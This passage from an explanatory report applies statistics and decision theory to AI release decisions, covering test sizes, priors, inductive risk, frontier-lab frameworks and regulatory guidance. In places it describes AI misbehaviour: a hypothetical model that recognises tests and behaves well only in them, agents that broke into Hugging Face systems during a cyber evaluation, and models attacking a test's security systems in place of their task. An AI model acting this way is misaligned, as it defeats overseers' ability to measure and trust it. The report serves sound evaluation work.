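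Like other plans that allow no failures, this one would usually reject an acceptable model. A model with a true harmful-output rate of 0.5% has a 1% chance of producing 915 clean runs in a row. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of clean outputs would fail a model that produces no harmful outputs just as often. If the plan allows some harmful outputs, each one doubles the odds that the model is unacceptable, and it takes about 138 more clean runs to offset it. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would need about 3,000 runs on average to reach the required odds.

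If the assumption about detection fails, a clean result can make it more likely that the model is unacceptable. Suppose the unacceptable model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, so that it misbehaves in 0.1% of test runs instead of 1%, while the acceptable model misbehaves in 0.5% of runs, in tests and in deployment. The unacceptable model then has a 40% chance of producing 915 clean runs, compared with 1% for the acceptable one. A clean result would therefore multiply the odds that the model is unacceptable by about 39.

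Kaur therefore replaces the two harm rates with two elicitation rates, the probabilities that the test procedure produces harm from an unacceptable model and from an acceptable one. Suppose a skilled red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. Each failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by nine, so three failures are enough for a loss ratio of 100. If the campaign would succeed against 85% of acceptable models, each failure divides the odds by only 1.5, and twelve failures are needed.

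These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. Measuring the first rate requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and measuring the second requires one known to be acceptable. A campaign also counts as a single trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the tester chooses each prompt based on the earlier answers.

### When another test is worth its cost

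A test is worth running only if some possible result would change the decision. Its value is the expected loss of deciding now minus the expected loss of deciding after the test.

Suppose the company considers testing version A in new scenarios, with one run in each. A Beta(2, 36) distribution roughly matches what the hierarchical model implies about version A's rate. Under this distribution, the rate has a 44% chance of being above 5% and a 95% interval of 0.7% to 14%. With costs of \$1 million and \$100,000, the company should currently hold version A back, at an expected loss of \$55,800. No test can be worth more than \$55,800, since even perfect information could only reduce the expected loss to zero.

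To value a test of 100 new scenarios, the company works through every result it might see:

1. For each possible number of cases, it updates the Beta distribution and finds the chance that the rate exceeds 5%.
2. It picks the action with the lower expected loss. Here it would release after two cases or fewer and hold back after three or more.
3. It weights each of those losses by the probability of the result, which the Beta distribution also provides, and adds them up.

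The total is \$41,300, so the test is worth about \$14,500. If each new scenario costs \$120 to write, check and run, the test costs \$12,000 and is worth doing.

| New scenarios | Release if cases are at most | Value of the test | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | never | \$0 | \$4,800 | −\$4,800 |
| 100 | 2 | \$14,500 | \$12,000 | \$2,500 |
| 200 | 6 | \$24,900 | \$24,000 | \$900 |

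Testing only 40 new scenarios would waste money, because even if all 40 results were clean, the chance that the rate is unsafe would be just above 9%. The 40 scenarios could still be useful as the first stage of a longer test, which the company could stop early if the results were bad.

To value a test that runs in stages, a decision-maker starts at the last stage and works backwards. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) sets out such a calculation for an AI agent that must decide whether to act on stored information, decline to act, or spend resources on another check. The agent may act only if the expected loss is low enough and the probability of serious harm is below a separate limit. The second condition would suit a company that won't accept more than a certain chance of serious harm, whatever the expected gain.

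A developer and the public can also value the same test differently. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a drug company that decides before each trial whether the chance of approval justifies the cost. The company may give up on a drug that would have been worth much more to society than to the company. In simulations based on antibiotics, running trials in stages, with a regulator repaying part of the cost of successful ones, raised the benefit to society by more than 35% over standard trials. Hazard tests raise a different incentive problem, because a developer that is free to release a model has little reason to pay for a test that mainly protects other people.

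The budget may not cover every useful test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) considers an evaluation necessary only if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. It notes that effectiveness has several dimensions, so someone may have to judge which differences matter. For version A, 100 new scenarios would reduce uncertainty about the range of situations, while labelling more runs would reduce uncertainty about the judge. The calculation above assumes a perfect judge and scenarios that represent real use. If either assumption is wrong, the test is worth less than \$14,500.

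### When nobody agrees on a prior

The expected-loss rule requires a probability, and people may disagree too much about the prior to settle on one. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (Manski, 2019) describes two rules that don't require a probability. Under maximin, you choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, you choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best action in the same circumstances.

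Maximin and minimax regret can disagree when the possible loss is small compared with the possible gain. Suppose releasing a spelling tool gains \$100,000 if it works and loses \$10,000 if it doesn't, while holding it back gains nothing. The maximin choice is to hold the tool back, because releasing it could lose \$10,000. The minimax regret choice is to release it, because the largest possible regret is \$10,000 from releasing it and \$100,000 from holding it back.

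To apply minimax regret to test results, the company chooses a cutoff before the test by calculating each cutoff's expected regret at every possible true rate. With 200 independent runs, a 5% limit and a loss ratio of 10, the best rule is to release a version with at most five cases. With a loss ratio of 7, the cutoff rises to six. Version A had six cases, so the company would hold it back at a ratio of 10 and release it at a ratio of 7, as it would with a uniform prior. Avoiding a prior doesn't help with clustering, because the calculation still needs a statistical model of the runs.

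If partial release is possible, it is usually the minimax-regret choice. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that the rule always mixes two actions when either could be the better one. Without test data, a company with a loss ratio of 10 would release the version to 1/11 of its users. Its largest regret would then be 0.91 times the loss from a false alarm, compared with 1 times that loss if it held the version back from everyone. A staged release also produces data on real use. However, the calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which is false if a single user could cause a catastrophe.

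Minimax regret can conflict with strong evidence. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives an example with 1,000 observations in which the rule chooses one treatment although the success rates overwhelmingly favour the other. A Bayesian could justify that choice only with a prior under which the true difference between treatments must have one particular size, even after the data have made that size highly implausible. Another objection is that adding a third option can change which of the first two the rule ranks higher, even if nobody would choose the third.

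Precautionary rules give more weight to severe harm. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a partial history of research on cold fusion, states a mild version in which a more harmful possible outcome must be less probable before anyone can reasonably dismiss it. The expected-loss rule already implies this, because a higher loss ratio lowers the probability of harm that the company can accept.

A stronger version forbids release whenever a catastrophe is possible. This amounts to maximin, and it makes testing pointless because no finite number of clean runs can rule out a failure rate above 5%. The worst case therefore stays the same, and the rule always forbids release. If withholding release could also lead to a catastrophe, for example by delaying a defence against attacks, the rule forbids both actions.

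In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) objected that a rule based on the worst case treats nature as an opponent who knows what each person fears and arranges the world accordingly. He conceded that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when.

Caution can also build up unnoticed. If an evaluator multiplies four uncertain inputs to estimate risk and doubles each one to be safe, the estimate rises 16-fold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that evaluations which are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. Evaluators can keep their caution visible by using their best estimate of each input and putting the caution into the loss ratio.

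The company can often avoid choosing a single prior by checking the whole range. The five analyses of version A gave probabilities from 6% to 45%. All five support release if the loss ratio is below 1.2, and all five support holding back if it is above 15. Between those values, the decision depends on the choice of analysis, and data from more scenarios would be the most useful to add. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues more generally that when the evidence fits several theories, a decision-maker can compare policies across all of them without accepting any one as true. He criticises choosing one theory to get an exact prediction, which he calls "incredible certitude".

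### Should scientists weigh the costs of error?

So far, the evaluator has supplied a probability and the company has supplied the loss ratio. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can fully separate these two tasks.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make an ethical judgement when they accept or reject a hypothesis, whether they notice it or not. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

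Jeffrey replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people act on those probabilities. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test. The evidence that it contains no active virus might be strong enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. Accepting or rejecting the hypothesis would then be wrong for either the doctor or the vet, but both could use a probability. Similarly, a 12% chance that version A is unsafe may be acceptable for drafting internal notes, where the loss ratio might be 3, but not for making payments, where it might be 50.

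Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that announcing a probability of 12% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 12%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. He admitted that the objection was a serious difficulty for his view, and perhaps a fatal one, but he didn't think it rescued Rudner's. The objection has force in Version A because the 12% depends on treating the runs as independent. An evaluator who reports only that number has in effect accepted an assumption that the hierarchical model does not make.

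*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) moved the dispute to earlier stages of research. Its main example is a 1978 Dow Chemical study in which researchers fed dioxin to rats. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven experts couldn't agree on how to classify some of the slides and settled them by majority vote. Calling every borderline slide harmless tends to understate the danger, which can lead to weak regulation, while calling every one cancerous tends to overstate it, which can impose needless costs on industry. Douglas argues that scientists must weigh these consequences when they classify slides, because policy makers never see the individual slides and so can't do the weighing themselves.

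Evaluators face the same problem with borderline runs, such as the two in which version A deleted a log and then restored it. If they leave those two out, the chance that the rate exceeds 5% falls from 12% to 2.6%, and the highest loss ratio that justifies release rises from 7.3 to 38. A company with a loss ratio of 20 would therefore approve the release only if its evaluators left out the two runs.

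Blinding scorers to which version produced each run stops them from favouring one version, but a scorer who is lenient about every borderline run will still make each version's rate look too low. Douglas supports blinding where it works, though in the dioxin study the pathologists could recognise the high-dose slides from other liver damage.

Douglas doesn't count values as evidence, so wanting a model to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. Her view is therefore compatible with that of Summerfield and colleagues, who insist that high stakes shouldn't lower the standard for evidence of scheming, as long as the evaluator separates how strong the evidence is from which conclusion to favour when a case is unclear.

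In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with the critics of Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Part of her argument is about the form in which advisers must report their results. For example, an evaluator who has to sort models into "low", "medium" and "high" risk must decide how to treat a model near a boundary.

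Jeffrey's advice works well for the last step, because an evaluator who reports the probability under each reasonable scoring rule lets readers apply their own loss ratios. For version A, that means reporting both 12% and 2.6%, along with the higher figures from the hierarchical model. But a large test involves hundreds of small judgements, and nobody can report the results under every combination of them. Douglas is right that someone has to choose which error to risk in those judgements. The evaluator can write that choice into the scoring instructions before the test, for example by counting every borderline run as misbehaviour, and publish the instructions with the results.

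## How safety frameworks and official guidance use the numbers

The developers of the most capable AI models make some of these choices in advance, in published safety frameworks that set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Government bodies have also begun to issue guidance on testing models and reporting the results.

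### Proof of danger or failure to rule it out

A developer can apply a threshold to uncertain evidence in two ways. Under a proof-of-danger rule, the developer acts only if the whole interval for a rate lies above the margin. Under a rule-out rule, the developer acts unless the whole interval lies below the margin. The table applies both rules to the company's 5% margin, with one run in each new scenario. The intervals for results with no cases use the one-sided 95% bound.

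| Result | Interval for the rate | Proof-of-danger rule | Rule-out rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases in 20 new scenarios | 0% to 14% | Don't act | Act |
| No cases in 100 new scenarios | 0% to 3% | Don't act | Don't act |
| Version A, hierarchical model with uniform priors | 0.9% to 15% | Don't act | Act |
| 20 cases in 100 new scenarios | 13% to 29% | Act | Act |

A proof-of-danger rule requires a developer to act only if tests show danger, so a developer that runs no tests never has to act. A rule-out rule requires action unless tests rule danger out, so the same developer would always have to act. The first rule therefore rewards developers for testing less, and the second rewards them for testing more.

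A rule-out rule causes more false alarms. Suppose a version's true rate is 2%, well below the 5% margin, and the company tests it in 100 new scenarios. The upper bound is below 5% only if at most one case occurs, so the company would have to act about 60% of the time.

Each policy also implies a loss ratio under the expected-loss rule. A company that holds a version back only when it is at least 95% sure that the version is unsafe treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed hazard. The ratio is reversed if the company releases a version only when it is at least 95% sure that the version is safe. Version A's probability of being unsafe was between 6% and 45%, depending on the analysis, so the company would release it under the first policy and hold it back under the second.

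### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI used both kinds of reasoning for GPT-6 Astra within a month. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It based this judgement on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and called the results preliminary.

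This possibility was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and to begin monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent. OpenAI also said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. The framework required this slowdown, according to Axios in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

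On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Under a rule that required action only once danger was proven, OpenAI would have had no obligation to act until then, more than three weeks later.

The phrase "cannot rule out" could describe a 2% chance or a 60% chance, and outsiders can't tell what chance would have been low enough for OpenAI to continue as before. A developer could fix this by stating in its framework what evidence would count as ruling out a capability.

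### When one success is enough

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

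Both conditions are about what a model can do, and neither specifies a success rate. A model that breaks into a well-protected system once can clearly do so, and a confidence interval adds nothing to that conclusion. The important question is whether the success is valid, because the model might have seen the solution in training, had help from a person or taken a shortcut that wouldn't exist in a real system.

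Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the solutions had been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These discoveries are stronger evidence of Astra's ability than the perfect score, because it couldn't have learned about unreported flaws from published solutions.

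In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a browser's protections and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. Whether these results cover "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. Successes against other kinds of system would help answer that question, but more attempts on the same browser wouldn't settle it.

Failures are much weaker evidence about capability than successes. If a model fails in all 10 attempts at an attack, its success rate could still be as high as 26%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 10 attempts about 90% of the time, yet an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The evaluators may also have given the model poor instructions or too little time. Ruling out a capability therefore takes many attempts and a serious effort to get the model's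 best performance.

### Three or six successes in ten attempts

Other decisions depend on how often a model succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack. Results have included 3 successes in 10 attempts and 6 in 10. The table shows several ways to summarise these results.

| Summary | 3 successes in 10 | 6 successes in 10 |
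|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 30% | 60% |
| 95% Wilson interval | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |
| Succeeded at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Succeeded in most attempts | No | Yes |

Both results meet the threshold if it requires only that a model can complete the attack at all. If it requires a true success rate of at least 50%, neither result shows whether the model meets it, because both intervals include 50%.

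The two results also don't show that one model is better than the other. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37, and Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −12 to 60 percentage points. An evaluator would need about 40 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%.

Even 40 attempts would measure success on only one network, which counts as a single scenario. To claim that a model can attack company networks in general, a developer needs to test it on more networks.

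### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI released Astra despite the model's Critical designation. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and it planned to limit access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, initially to a small group of testers. Unlike the designation, the release decision depends on rates, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it exceeds its authority.

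In one of OpenAI's evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If every attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be higher or lower, because some requests may always fail and others may usually work. OpenAI also has other protections, including classifiers that detect misuse.

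Another evaluation measured whether a model would attack the security systems around a test instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI built this evaluation after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none, both with production safeguards off.

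OpenAI's announcement gives these percentages without the number of tests. The number hardly matters for the comparison. Even with 25 independent tests per model, a split of 14 to 0 would have a p-value of about 0.00001. It matters much more for Astra's own rate:

| Tests with no attempted attack | 95% upper bound on Astra's rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

All three rows would support the claim that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. But an upper bound of 11% would give little reassurance about a model with Critical cyber capabilities, and the bound applies only to situations like those tested. OpenAI said that Astra's system card, the technical report it publishes with a model, would give more detail.

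### Anthropic's finding on research speed

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of research speed. Anthropic used a doubling as the margin for judging whether the change was large enough to matter, so the finding is convincing only if the evidence rules out a speed-up that large. For example, an estimated speed-up of 1.4 times with an interval from 0.9 to 2.2 would not rule out a doubling.

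An estimate of research speed can also depend heavily on its inputs. Suppose AI makes some of the researchers' work $k$ times faster, and that this work used to take up a share $w$ of their time. If nothing else changes, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-w) + w/k}$$

If AI makes 60% of the work five times faster, research as a whole becomes 1.9 times faster. If the share is 65%, research becomes 2.1 times faster. An error of 5 percentage points in the share is therefore enough to change the conclusion, and researchers may find it hard to estimate the share that precisely.

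The word "sustained" also needs a definition. Suppose a developer requires three consecutive monthly estimates above 2. If the true speed-up is 2.2, and random error gives each estimate an independent 70% chance of being above 2, any given three months would meet the requirement only 34% of the time. Requiring several months avoids an alarm over one unusual result, but it makes a real doubling easier to miss. An outsider can check a negative finding only if the developer publishes the monthly estimates, their uncertainty and the rule for combining them.

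### What the EU and NIST ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate three properties:

- Internal validity, meaning that the results are sound for the test itself.
- External validity, meaning that the results carry over to real-world conditions.
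- Reproducibility, meaning that others can repeat the evaluation and get consistent results.

These properties rule out some bad practices, but they don't determine how many runs are enough or how wide an interval is acceptable. For version A, the company could argue that 200 runs are enough to estimate the rate on its 20 scenarios, but it would still have to show that those scenarios resemble real use.

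AI 800-2, NIST's guidance on automated benchmark tests, is also voluntary. NIST presented it as an initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests can't meet every evaluation objective. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, covers the statistical models for shared questions.

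According to Arawjo, NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute have proposed guidelines that ask evaluators to report confidence intervals and reduce automated judges' errors. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the Box Commons asked NIST to consider non-technical readers, because test results increasingly inform certification, regulation and insurance. These readers may need to know both how to compute an interval and what it implies for a decision.

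More detailed advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), it recommends that evaluators:

- use a power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of test items
- run each item several times
- report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals
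- check automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample
- keep full logs, with the model version, provider, code version and settings

The Network also tells evaluators to tune their prompts and settings on different items from those they use for the final result. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final result, but calls this a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items usually matters more. With that split, the company would have only four to six of its 20 scenarios for the final result. If a version behaved well in all six, the share of scenarios that provoke misbehaviour could still be as high as 39%, so the company should write new scenarios for the final test.

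This guidance still leaves the most important statistical choices to the evaluator. If asked to report an interval for version A, the evaluator could ignore shared scenarios or account for them, which would make the interval more than twice as wide. Either interval would satisfy the request. The Network's guidance also excludes propensity evaluations and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't tell the company how to decide whether to release version A.

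Guidance on other kinds of evaluation is still developing. In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help that AI gives people with a task (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is also in the new name of the NIST centre responsible for this work.

Even the basic recommendations would change common practice. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Only 34% specified which risks they didn't cover. They recommend calling a pass-or-fail rate an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability",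 so that readers don't mistake it for the risk in real use.

### What an outsider needs to check the decision

Developers increasingly present their reasons for a release as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A test result is evidence, and it supports a claim about safety only if certain assumptions about the judge, the scenarios and real use hold.

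Some of those assumptions will be simplifications. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend listing these simplifications and showing that each is "true enough" for the decision (*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, 2026). Treating version A's runs as independent is true enough for estimating the average rate on the 20 scenarios, but not for estimating the rate in the wider population.

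A developer may have to keep some details secret, such as a working method of attack. It can still publish the outcome of each run under a scenario number and let an independent auditor inspect the rest. For an outsider to check the decision, the report should contain:

- The exact claim, the target quantity, the margin of concern and the date on which the developer fixed them.
- The model version, scaffold, settings and safeguards used in the test, and how they differ from those in the released product.
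- How the evaluators wrote and selected the scenarios, including any they discarded or used for tuning.
- The outcome of every run, grouped by scenario, and the rule for stopping the test.
- The judge's instructions, and the human labels used to estimate its errors.
- The interval, the method behind it, and the results under other reasonable methods and scoring rules.
- The assumptions that the data can't check, such as whether the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.
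- The decision rule, including whether the developer acts on proof of danger or on failure to rule it out, and the loss ratio it used.
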